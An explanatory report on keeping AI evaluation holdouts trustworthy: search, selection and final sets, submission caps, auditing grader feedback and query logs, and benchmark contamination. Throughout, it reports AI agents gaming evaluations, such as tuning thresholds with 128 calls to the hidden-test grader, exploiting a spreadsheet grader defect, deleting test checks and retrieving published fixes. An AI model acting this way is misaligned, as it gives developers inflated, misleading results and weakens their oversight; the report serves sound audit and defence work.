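### One set for search, one for selection, one opened once

A loop can search on development data and use held-out data only to choose among the finalists. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight combinatorial problems, including scheduling cars on an assembly line and loading a ship. An LLM rewrote the formal description of each problem so that a standard solver would find solutions faster.

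Each problem had 8 instances for search, 8 for selection and 16 for the final test. The researchers sorted the instances by how long the original description took to solve, split them into eight equal groups, and drew one search instance, one selection instance and two test instances from each group. All three sets therefore covered the same range of difficulty, which matters when a set has only eight instances.

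Each run produced 100 rewrites, and the loop kept every one that set a new speed record on the search instances. After the search, it timed these record-holders and the original on the selection instances and returned the fastest. For all ten search strategies, this gave a higher average speed-up on the test instances than returning the last record-holder. Some of the benefit came from being able to return the original, which 67 of the 240 runs did.

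Some overfitting remained after selection. In 173 runs, a rewrite was faster than the original on the selection instances, but in 29 of these (17%) it was no faster on the test instances. Without this third set, those 29 rewrites would have been counted as improvements.

*RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses new held-out data for every decision. Its loop edits the rubric an LLM follows to score student work. It uses four sets of human-scored answers: one to find errors to fix, one to tune a model that predicts which edits will help, a certification set to decide whether to accept an edit, and one for the final test. The researchers divide the certification set in advance, and each round uses a part that no earlier round has used.

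An edit targets one boundary between scores, such as whether an essay deserves at least a 4. To pass, it must correct at least 80% of the wrong decisions at that boundary and spoil no more than 8% of the right decisions at each protected boundary. Both the observed rates and their confidence bounds must meet these limits.

Pu and colleagues calculate how many answers this requires with three protected boundaries and a total error probability of 5%, split equally among four bounds so that each gets 1.25%. Showing that an edit spoils less than 8% of the decisions that were right before requires at least 53 such decisions, even if it spoils none of them, because 0.92⁵³ is just below 0.0125. Showing that it corrects more than 80% of the decisions that were wrong before requires at least 20 of those, even if it corrects them all. A round therefore needs at least 73 answers, or at least 99 if the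 guarantee is to hold jointly over five rounds.

Their certification set for student essays has 1,500 answers, enough for 20 rounds of 73 answers each. A run of 100 rounds would leave only 15 per round, too few to certify anything. A loop that uses fresh data for every decision can run for only a limited number of rounds, which its designers can calculate before it starts.

In one comparison, 3.2% of previously correct decisions became wrong on the test under the formal rule, compared with 7.8% under a gate based only on the observed rates. Agreement with human markers was slightly lower under the formal rule, at 45.1 compared with 46.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. This difference is hard to attribute to the rule as written, because the edits chosen for testing corrected 16.2% of their target errors on average, and an edit with a rate like that should almost never pass an 80% requirement.

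Public benchmarks use tiers as well. The ARC Prize foundation divides the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, its 2025 benchmark of abstract puzzles for AI systems, by who can see them. Anyone can study 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks. Another 120 tasks are semi-private. ARC Prize uses them for its own leaderboard, which includes commercial models that run on their developers' servers, and for the live leaderboard of its Kaggle competition. The last 120 are private and decide the final ranking of the competition, where programs run without internet access.

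The semi-private set is a scored holdout, and the private set is a final one. Testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles, though not the solutions, to another company's computers, so ARC Prize can't promise that nobody else has seen them. A separate private set limits the damage if the semi-private tasks leak. With 120 tasks, a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±9 points.

### Caps on submissions

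A holdout lasts longer if each optimizer gets fewer scores, but to enforce a limit the organizers have to know who is submitting. The ImageNet challenge allowed two submissions a week to the server that held its test labels. In June 2015 the organizers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit would have allowed fewer than 50. They asked the team not to submit again for 12 months.

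Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, 0.24 points lower than Google's 4.82%. The test had 100,000 images, so the standard error of a score near 95% accuracy is only 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good and unrelated models would score about 0.19 points too high by luck, and the best of the permitted 48 about 0.15 points. The extra submissions would therefore have added only about 0.04 points, and less if the models made similar predictions. But luck among the permitted 48 could still produce more than half of a 0.24-point lead. A submission cap that works when models differ widely becomes too generous as the leaders' scores converge.

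A cap on submissions also doesn't limit what an optimizer does with each one. Anthropic's research agents could fit most of their exploits into the submissions they had, so they didn't need extra accounts.

### When to retire a holdout, and what it costs

A final holdout becomes a scored one as soon as someone changes the candidate because of its result. For a scored holdout, designers can set a budget before the loop starts. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the number of bits the grader can return before the guaranteed 95% margin exceeds ε:

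b = (2ε²n − ln 40) / ln 2.

For a margin of five points, 1,000 items allow only one yes-or-no reply, 2,000 allow nine, 5,000 allow 30 and 10,000 allow 66. If the grader returns exact accuracies, 10,000 items allow five replies. The experiments with ordinary explorers showed that a holdout can stay accurate far beyond these worst-case limits, but developers who exceed them need fresh data to show that their scores are still accurate.

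A holdout sometimes needs to be retired before its budget runs out. If its answers leak, every later score is suspect. If the best candidates differ by less than the noise, scores on the holdout can no longer distinguish them, and a larger or harder holdout is needed even if nobody has overfitted to the current one.

It is easiest to prepare replacement holdouts at the start. Designers can divide one collection into several holdouts, keeping related items in the same holdout, and start using the next one when they retire the current one. They can then add the retired items to the development set, which gives the loop more training material. A replacement collected years later may differ in difficulty, as the lower scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test suggest.

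Replacing a holdout, even with new items from the same source, makes scores harder to compare. Suppose two versions are each about 80% accurate and give different results on 12% of items. If both run on the same 400 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.7 points. If each runs on a different set of 400, the standard error is 2.8 points, and reducing it to 1.7 would take more than twice as many items in each set.

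Developers can avoid this loss by running the current best version on the new set before testing anything else on it. Its score will usually drop, because it was selected partly for lucky results on the old set. The drop doesn't mean the version has become worse, and the new score is the right baseline for later changes. Comparing older versions requires rerunning them too, which is impossible for a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. A long-lived leaderboard may then have to start a new series of results and keep the old one only as a record.

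## How is score feedback audited for leakage?

An audit of score feedback checks whether the optimizer learned more about the held-out answers than the designers meant to reveal. A leak usually causes no error, and the resulting scores look like ordinary progress, so auditors have to search for it. Before the loop starts, they can list everything the grader returns. While it runs, they can examine the query log, and afterwards they can test the selected candidate with controls.

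### Everything the grader returns

The score is only part of a grader's reply. For each part, the auditor asks what it could reveal about a single item.

| Part of the reply | What it can reveal about one item | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Whether one changed prediction was right | Fewer digits, or a new score only after a clear improvement |
| Score per category | The same, in every category at once | Large categories, or a total only |
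| Error messages and printed output | The input, and sometimes the expected answer | One fixed message for every failure |
| Response time | Which item stopped or slowed the grader | Run every item and reply after a fixed delay |
| Rankings and other participants' results | Whether a change moved one account past another | Treat nearly equal scores as ties |

Category scores need particular care because they can reveal labels faster than a total score. Suppose a holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no items in 200 categories of five. With only a total score, an optimizer that changes one prediction at a time needs 1,000 queries to recover every label. With category scores, it can change one prediction in every category at once, so it needs only five queries, one to start and four with changes. With ten categories of 100 items, it would need 100 queries.

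A good candidate can reveal many of these labels in a single query. If it is 90% accurate and its errors are independent, about 59% of the categories will score five out of five, which confirms every label in them. Overlapping groups can also reveal the result for a single item. If one reported group has 50 items and another has 49 of those items, the difference between their numbers of right answers shows whether the remaining item was answered correctly.

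A group's name doesn't always indicate its size. *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents try to match published scientific results, returns a raw score for each instance of a task. That score reveals little about any one example if the instance is a dataset of thousands, but it is an item-level result if the instance is a single problem.

Error messages can reveal more than scores do, because a candidate program can be written to crash and print the input it was reading. Withholding error messages and printed output prevents this. Published graders need checking too. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) found that agents could exploit several graders from earlier work to get high scores, and corrected those graders.

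Feedback written by a language model also needs checking for leaks. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) studies a teacher model that comments on a student model's answers, in some conditions after seeing the solution. A separate AI judge compared the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's comment, and found leaks in at most 5% of comments. That rate is low for a single comment, but if each comment had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 20 comments would be 64%.

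A written rule makes the inventory easier to enforce. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes one for student assignments. The course server may return pass or fail for the whole submission, a coarse score range, the distance to the best results or a leaderboard position. It should not return hidden inputs or outputs, or labels or errors for single items. Every student gets the same number of queries. However, a leaderboard position is safe only if students don't pool their accounts, since Zheng's attack recovers labels by comparing the ranks of two accounts.

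An auditor can also test the grader directly by changing one hidden label in a private copy, submitting the same candidate to both versions, and comparing the complete replies, including response times. An exact total score should change by one item. Anything else that changes depends on that label and belongs in the inventory. This test is an inference from the definition of leakage, and it finds only the leaks that the chosen candidates trigger.

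The inventory should cover the task description too. According to *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a code review of a system that extracts facts from datasheets found that the agent's prompt contained the graded answers. The software had copied each question's full specification into the prompt, including the expected value and the grading tolerance. The people who described the questions had also paraphrased many of the answers.

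Feedback may leak less often than files and test procedures do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an audit of 36 AutoLab tasks, 24 of which had a shortcut that could affect the score. Nineteen of these shortcuts came from the evaluation pipeline or exposed hidden state, often because grading files were in the agent's workspace. None came from the grader's feedback. An auditor with little time should therefore check the files first.

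### Reading the query log

A useful log records the time of each query, the account, the submitted predictions or program, and the grader's version and full reply. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark with an isolated grader and a fixed submission limit, logs requests so that others can reproduce, regrade and audit the results.

The auditor counts queries across all accounts that share information to measure how much feedback the optimizer received. To learn how the optimizer used that feedback, the auditor also compares the submissions with one another. Honest revisions usually change many predictions at once, as they did in Nakajima's runs. A series of submissions that each differ from an earlier one by a single prediction suggests that the optimizer is inferring labels.

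The random-guess attack instead produces many submissions that score near chance and agree with one another on about half the items, followed by one that scores much higher. Both patterns are inferences from how the attacks work, and an attacker can disguise them. For instance, an attacker that already knows some labels can change its predictions for those items along with the prediction it is testing, then subtract the known effect of those changes from the score.

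A third pattern is a series of candidates that differ only in one setting. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case among 800 runs by AI research agents. An agent using the model GLM-5.2 had trained classifiers on three datasets of network traffic. It still had to choose a threshold for each, the predicted probability above which the classifier reports an attack.

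The agent chose the thresholds using the hidden test, although it could have used data held out from training. It wrote a script that tried many values, sent the resulting predictions to the grader, read back the accuracy and kept whichever threshold scored best. The submission log recorded 128 grader calls, and the final thresholds were 0.99992, 0.9955 and 0.9138. Fei and colleagues conclude that this tuning produced much of the agent's reported lead over the best published result.

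Choosing among a few dozen thresholds would alone cause little overfitting on a large test set, because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same predictions. But the sweep can also adapt the classifier to differences between the test and training data, which someone using it on new traffic could not do because they would have no labels. The gain could therefore hold up on more items from the same test source and still exaggerate what the method can do without feedback.

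Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues looked for similar behaviour with an automatic rule. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), they gave agents a tool that scored their current submission against the test labels whenever they asked. The rule flagged a run as likely hill-climbing, or searching for the answer by score, if it met both of these conditions:

1. The agent called the scoring tool at least five times.
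2. At least half of the repeated calls followed only file edits, with no code run in between.

The rule flagged 210 of 4,800 runs, or 4.4%. The share varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Test items | Flagged with Qwen-122B | Flagged with Step-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating galaxy redshifts | 20 | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| Answering astronomy questions | 152 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 613 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
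| Predicting RNA structures | 300 | 2.8% | 4.0% |

About two thirds of the flagged runs came from the galaxy task, where some agents called the tool up to 111 times while adjusting the last step of their method. Roughly 720 runs had five or more calls, but the second condition excluded about 70% of them.

Excluding the flagged runs changed the average results very little. The researchers measured how much of the gap between a plain language model and a specialist scientific model each agent closed, leaving out the astronomy questions, where the plain model was already better. For Qwen-122B, the average fell from 0.923 to 0.922, compared with 0.822 without the tool. For Step-3.7-Flash, it fell from 0.889 to 0.878, compared with 0.865 without the tool. That second drop removes almost half of the tool's apparent benefit, although excluding the runs also changed the mix of tasks.

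These comparisons can't show how much the remaining runs overfitted, because the tool and the final evaluation used the same labels. The rule also misses an agent that runs code before each call. Taken literally, it would not flag the 128-call script, which computed new predictions for every threshold. But it could flag an agent that called the tool several times while correcting the format of its answer file.

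### Controls on the result

A log can show suspicious behaviour without showing how much it raised the score. Controls measure that effect by changing one part of the experiment.

| Control | What it detects | What it misses | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hidden labels | Gains from noise or from inferring labels | Leaked copies of the real answers, memorized answers | Inference from theory |
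| A few reversed labels | Recovery of much of the answer key | Recovery of a handful of labels | Inference from theory |
| Rescoring on the final holdout | Gains limited to the scored items | Shortcuts and grader errors common to both sets | Published practice |
| New random seeds | A lucky training run | Leaked information stored in code or settings | Published practice for measuring variation; its use in a leakage audit is an inference |

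For the first control, the auditor replaces the hidden labels with coin flips and reruns the whole loop with the same release rule and number of queries. Learning about the task can no longer help the optimizer, so any reliable gain comes from noise or leakage. Dwork and colleagues applied the same principle in a simulation with coin-flip labels.

Some gain is normal even then. With 1,000 binary items and 100 queries, a loop that keeps the best of 100 unrelated candidates will score about 54%. The weighted vote described earlier would reach about 62%, enough to stand out. Changing one prediction at a time would reach only 55%, which is too close to the result of ordinary selection to identify from the score. It would be obvious in the log, though.

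This control can also change the optimizer's behaviour. An agent that sees no progress may give up, or may try harder to exploit the grader than it would have with real labels. If the agent has found an old file of the real answers, copying them will score about 50% against the random labels, so the leak will go unnoticed.

A version that takes less work reverses a few labels in the real holdout. Suppose the auditor reverses 50 of 1,000 binary labels, chosen at random. A candidate with 80% accuracy should match about 10 of the reversed labels by mistake, give or take three. If it matches 40, information about the labels has almost certainly reached it. The reversals also make real differences in accuracy between candidates look a tenth smaller. An optimizer that infers only five labels will probably escape detection, because on average only one in 20 labels is reversed.

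Rescoring the selected candidate on the final holdout is a more direct test of the gain. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sets and p is the accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Suppose a candidate scores 84% on 2,000 scored items and 81% on 2,000 final ones. The standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so the three-point gap is outside the 95% interval of ±2.4 points expected by chance for a candidate fixed in advance. The first score is probably inflated, but the auditor can't conclude that answers leaked. Picking the best of 100 equally good, unrelated candidates would inflate the score by about two points on average, and chance could easily account for the rest. With only 100 items in each set, the interval would be about ±10.5 points, and rescoring would miss all but the largest gaps.

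A change in the grader can also produce a gap. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that regrading the same recorded runs changed scores by −7 to +2.5 points on airline tasks and by as much as −82 points on telecom tasks. The regrading applied new criteria or rebuilt the test environment without some of the original tools. Auditors should therefore first regrade the candidate on the original items and check that its score has not changed.

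Rescoring with the same grader can't reveal that grader's mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a rewritten prompt that adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The judge would probably have rewarded that vocabulary on new items too, so finding the problem took a separate measure of the task.

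For the last control, the auditor retrains the selected candidate with new random seeds. Suppose the original run scored 85%, while ten new runs average 82% with a standard deviation of one point. The original is three standard deviations above the average, which is about the expected result of picking the best of 500 seeds. The original model may still be better than the retrained ones, and the final holdout can show whether it is. Rebuilding the candidate from a short description, as Bertran and colleagues did, is a stricter test because it also discards the code.

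Reruns are informative only if the results are fairly stable. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each agent configuration five times and found that about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was between runs of the same configuration. The 95% interval for an average of five runs was about ±92% of the distance between a trivial score and the specialist model's score on the galaxy task, compared with ±13% on the DNA task.

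### Reviewing the evidence

Reading every run is slow, so researchers often use an AI judge, as Chen and colleagues did for AgentPressureBench. Fei and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 runs. A model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked. An AI agent that could also open the code, data and logs found 80.7%, and the experts agreed with 85.4% of its findings. These figures cover 45 kinds of failure, so they don't show how well either judge detects leakage.

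People still have to keep the checks up to date. For *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the developers read runs after each batch of tests and add rules for new kinds of failure, which takes about one person-day per batch. An AI agent then applies a 13-item checklist that includes checks for hidden tests reaching the coding agent and for answers found on the web.

The audit itself needs testing on known cases. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which checks AI agents that build clinical risk models, included models with and without deliberate faults to see whether each check responded correctly. A leak there was an input recorded after the time of the prediction, such as the eventual length of a hospital stay. A filter that looked for suspicious names failed, but a check that traced each input's source still worked when the researchers renamed the inputs. An auditor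 of score feedback could similarly plant a script that infers labels and see whether the log analysis finds it.

When leaks are rare, false alarms can outnumber the leaks caught. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a leak, and a judge catches eight of them but also flags 2% of the clean runs. It will flag about 28 runs, and about 20 of those will be clean. A person should therefore examine the evidence before anyone disqualifies a result.

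The log itself can cause false alarms. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* found that 68% of 2,334 airline records listed actions the agent had not taken. The grader replayed the correct actions to check the result, and the software added them to the agent's record. A reviewer could easily have concluded that the agent had copied the answer key.

Even an accurate log isn't enough to determine whether the optimizer broke a rule. Tuning a threshold on development data is ordinary work, and the rules may also permit tuning it on a scored holdout within the query budget. Permitted tuning on the holdout is adaptive reuse rather than leakage, but it can still inflate the score, so the developers need a final holdout whether or not the tuning was allowed. In the 128-call case, the grader accepted every request and the judge that screened the run marked it valid, but Fei and colleagues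 considered the method improper. Designers can avoid such disputes by stating before the run which data the optimizer may tune on and how many scores it may use.

In *UserSWE*, reviewers can flag an attempt to cheat and still accept the score if the software blocked the attempt. They mark a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict.

An audit's results become another form of feedback if the optimizer sees them. Bao and colleagues let their agent revise its model after failed checks, but they ran those checks on a separate set of patients and opened the final test only after the agent had finished. They also avoided using the number of passed checks as a target, because an agent could optimize that number.

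After auditors find a leak, correcting the grader and rerunning the tests may not be enough. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* reran all its experiments with the answers removed from the prompt, but notes that new results don't undo design decisions made while the leak was open. It therefore used the project's history to establish which parts of the system predated the fix.

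## What can go wrong even when the held-out answers stay hidden?

Hiding a holdout's answers stops an optimizer from learning about particular items, but it doesn't help with faults that the holdout shares with the development set. If one grader marks both sets and accepts the same kinds of wrong answers in each, a candidate that exploits the error scores higher on both, and developers can easily mistake this for real improvement.

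### A hidden test with a faulty grader

EvoSkill v2's developers ran into this problem in an earlier version of their system. A spreadsheet cell with a formula stores both the formula and its last computed value. The grader for SpreadsheetBench v2 compared the stored values with those in a reference workbook without recalculating anything. Huang and colleagues report that the evolver, which was set to maximize the score, found this defect and wrote a skill instructing the solver to repair the text of a formula and never recalculate.

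The trick would work wherever the reference workbook contained out-of-date values, because recalculating would replace a matching value with a different one. When the researchers later filtered the tasks, they found some reference workbooks with this fault. Exploiting the fault required no held-out answers, so isolating the evolver could not have prevented it. The same skill could also have raised the held-out score, although Huang and colleagues do not report the size of its effect.

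Their current grader opens each workbook in LibreOffice, recalculates every formula and compares the values. If the recalculation fails, the grader records a grader failure instead of a zero. They recommend checking the grader before a run, and they have the user, not an agent, supply it. They also hide the grader's code from the evolver, but this gives limited protection because an optimizer can still compare passing and failing training attempts.

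Agents can exploit a grader without any optimization loop. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own agent tests for such cases. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a known software vulnerability and prove it by causing some effect, such as making the server unresponsive. Instead of using the vulnerability, GPT-4o kept sending one server random data until the server stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special handling for the tests. Those passes added only about one percentage point to its score, but a loop that keeps the best-scoring candidate would favour candidates that do this more often.

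*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that was built to exploit graders and scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### Tests that reject correct work

A grader can also fail good candidates. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, a repair counts only if the code passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the remaining tasks is probably lower, since models pass them more often.

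OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation by July 2026 after finding that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading.

Models nevertheless passed many of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The tests for some of those tasks may accept incomplete work. On others, a model may have guessed or memorized a detail that the tests required but the task description omitted.

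In an optimization loop, tests like these miss some real improvements and reward candidates that learn arbitrary details. If development and held-out tasks come from the same software project, learning that project's naming habits may raise scores on both. Wrong labels can do more direct damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led a prompt optimizer to remove correct compliance rules.

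### New inputs and an independent grader

The difference between a candidate's score and its true quality has two parts:

score − true quality = (score − grader's average on new items) + (grader's average on new items − true quality).

A holdout score can be too high because of both overfitting and the grader's own error. Suppose the grader passes a candidate on 84% of the scored items and 82% of a large set of new ones, but experts accept its work on only 70% of the new ones. The score is 14 points too high, with 2 points coming from overfitting and 12 from the grader. Testing on new items with the same grader would have revealed only the 2 points.

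| | Same grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Scored items | No new evidence | Exposes grader errors |
| New items | Exposes luck and inferred answers | Exposes both, but can't separate them without another comparison |

A grader that scores every candidate too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so it helps to measure the grader's error both before and after optimization. If the grader scored the starting version 3 points too high and the final version 12 points too high, 9 points of the measured improvement came from grader error.

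The independent grader could be a panel of experts or a set of tests written by someone who did not write the originals. A second AI judge is less reliable if it tends to favor the same answers as the first. Expert review is expensive, but checking a sample can be enough. If experts check 100 randomly chosen passes and find no mistakes, the rate of false passes is below 3% with 95% confidence. They should also check some failures. OpenAI found overly strict tests by examining tasks that models failed, while the loopholes CAISI found were among the passes.

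### Answers learned before the test

A language model may have trained on the held-out answers before the loop began. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software repositories, which many developers use as training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some tasks. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen during training.

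Memorized answers are hard to distinguish from broad knowledge. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models without a search tool on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions correctly, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. GPT-5.5 may have seen the questions, or it may know more than the smaller models. Either way, part of its BrowseComp score doesn't measure search ability.

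A language model may have memorized some of the holdout answers during training. If every candidate in the loop uses the same model, this may raise all their scores by a similar amount and leave the measured gain roughly right. But the gain becomes unreliable if the optimizer finds a prompt that makes the model recall more of those answers. When the development and holdout sets come from the same public benchmark, such a prompt could raise both scores. Withholding the answer file can't prevent this, so the holdout needs items that were unpublished when the model was trained.

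### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find answers it never memorized. CAISI stresses that this problem is separate from contaminated training data, because it can affect even a benchmark newer than the model. In its tests on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 found published solutions online in four instances. Answers can also be left in the test environment. CAISI found the solution to one Cybench task in a configuration file.

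Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of exposure:

1. In *benchmark metadata leakage*, a search returns addresses that point to the benchmark, such as a page with its name.
2. In *question-context leakage*, the agent opens a page with the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer.
3. In *explicit answer leakage*, it opens a page with both the question and the answer.

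They detected the first with a list of address patterns, the second by measuring how much text a page shared with the question, and the third with an AI judge. On one dataset that people had also labelled, the judge found 83.3% of the explicit leaks and had no false positives.

In a test on six medical benchmarks, the open research agent Tongyi DeepResearch found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, and to 1% to 8% of those in the other five. Exam-preparation websites, forums and data repositories had copied many of these questions.

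Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. The agent got 24.8% of all 149 right, but only 20.8% of the 77 for which they detected no contamination. That four-point difference may exist because the 77 questions were harder. The judge found explicit answers for only three of the 149. Without those answers, the agent's score would have been at most two points lower, so the detected answers explain at most half of the difference.

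Frequent leakage doesn't always inflate a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it. The inflation depends on both the leakage rate and what the agent could have answered anyway:

inflation = share of leaked questions × (accuracy on them with the leak − accuracy on them without it).

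Pang and colleagues measured both quantities for five agents on BrowseComp by comparing results with and without filters that blocked access to the benchmark. This is a stronger test than comparing results on different sets of questions, which may differ in difficulty.

| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those questions, unfiltered | Accuracy on those questions, filtered | Fall in overall score |
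|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |

The filters also changed a ranking. With them in place, Agents-A1 fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, below the 61.6% scored by the researchers' own model, Glasseeker-9B. The researchers stood to benefit from this comparison, but it shows that a modest leak can change which of two agents scores higher.

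The losses can be larger for software tasks, because the solution is often in the project's later history. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Attempts that retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying.

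Safeguards against this kind of leakage have to cover the candidate's tools. Pang and colleagues block websites that host the benchmark and URLs that contain its name, and they apply the same rules to search queries and results. This filter can still miss a forum post that copies a question without naming the benchmark. Blocking whole sites catches more copies but also removes legitimate sources.

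Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same isolated collection of documents, but the collection has to suit the benchmark. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no detected leaks on 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

Agents with internet access can also find the answers to software tests. CAISI allowed access so that agents could install the packages a task required, and in two tasks o3 used it to download a newer version of the library and read the fix. Preparing the packages in advance removes the need for a connection. Complete records of searches and visited pages help auditors find leaks that filters missed.

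### When the holdout comes from the wrong source

Even with a correct grader and no leaks, a holdout measures performance only on data like its own. Suppose 80% of its items are easy and the rest are hard, while 60% of the cases users bring are hard. Candidate A gets 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones right, and candidate B gets 85% of both.

| | Holdout | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 88% | 74% |
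| Candidate B | 85% | 85% |

The loop would select A, although B is 11 points better for users. A larger holdout from the same source would make the loop even more likely to choose A. If developers know each group's share of actual use, they can weight the two groups accordingly, but weighting can't help with kinds of cases that the holdout doesn't contain.

Published scores show similar reversals. In a comparison by Pang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp (65.8% to 59.2%) but lower on LiveBrowseComp (28.0% to 51.0%), which tests search on the live web. The figures come from reports that may have used different setups, so they don't isolate the effect of the questions. Even so, the reversal makes it risky to choose a search agent by its BrowseComp score alone.

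Held-out scores can also depend on the system around the candidate. Huang and colleagues tested EvoSkill's skills only with the language model the evolver had written them for, so the scores don't show whether the skills would help another model. Similarly, the dataset shortcuts that Anthropic's agents found would keep working on new items from the same datasets. Developers can detect such dependence with a second holdout from a different source that resembles the conditions in which people will use the candidate.

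Developers usually check a grader on outputs from the starting version. After many rounds of optimization, candidates may produce outputs unlike any the developers checked, and the grader may be less accurate on them. Experts therefore need to review outputs from the final candidate as well.

### Who holds the answers

A developer with access to a benchmark's answers can use them without leaving a trace in the scores. This was the central concern in a dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI created it with funding from OpenAI, which received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

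Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that the institute should have been more transparent. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

His statement covers more than the verbal agreement, because a developer can avoid training on the answers and still use them to choose between versions of a model. Outsiders could not verify either claim. To test models independently, Epoch then arranged a holdout of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

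A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large gap between a model's scores on held-out and other problems. If the model's true accuracy is 25%, its scores on the 50 held-out problems and 250 others could differ by up to 13 points through chance alone, at 95% confidence. Comparing the scores would probably expose a model that had memorized most of the solutions, but could miss one whose developers had used them to choose a slightly better version.

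### Which scores become public

Selective reporting can inflate a result even when nobody has an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models, and these votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

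Among 27 equally good, unrelated versions, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average by luck alone, and the public could not correct for this without knowing about the other 26. The votes also show what users like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

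The operators replied that every company could submit models for testing, that submitting more versions did not unfairly disadvantage others, and that they had published their pre-release testing policy in March 2024. They also objected to simulations that treated the differences between versions as luck, since some versions really are better.

Testing 27 versions can help a company find a better model and also inflate the winner's rating. The operators can remove the inflation by rating the released model only on votes cast after the company has chosen it. The company would still have the advantage of having learned more about users' preferences, which may produce a model that is better at winning votes without being more useful elsewhere.

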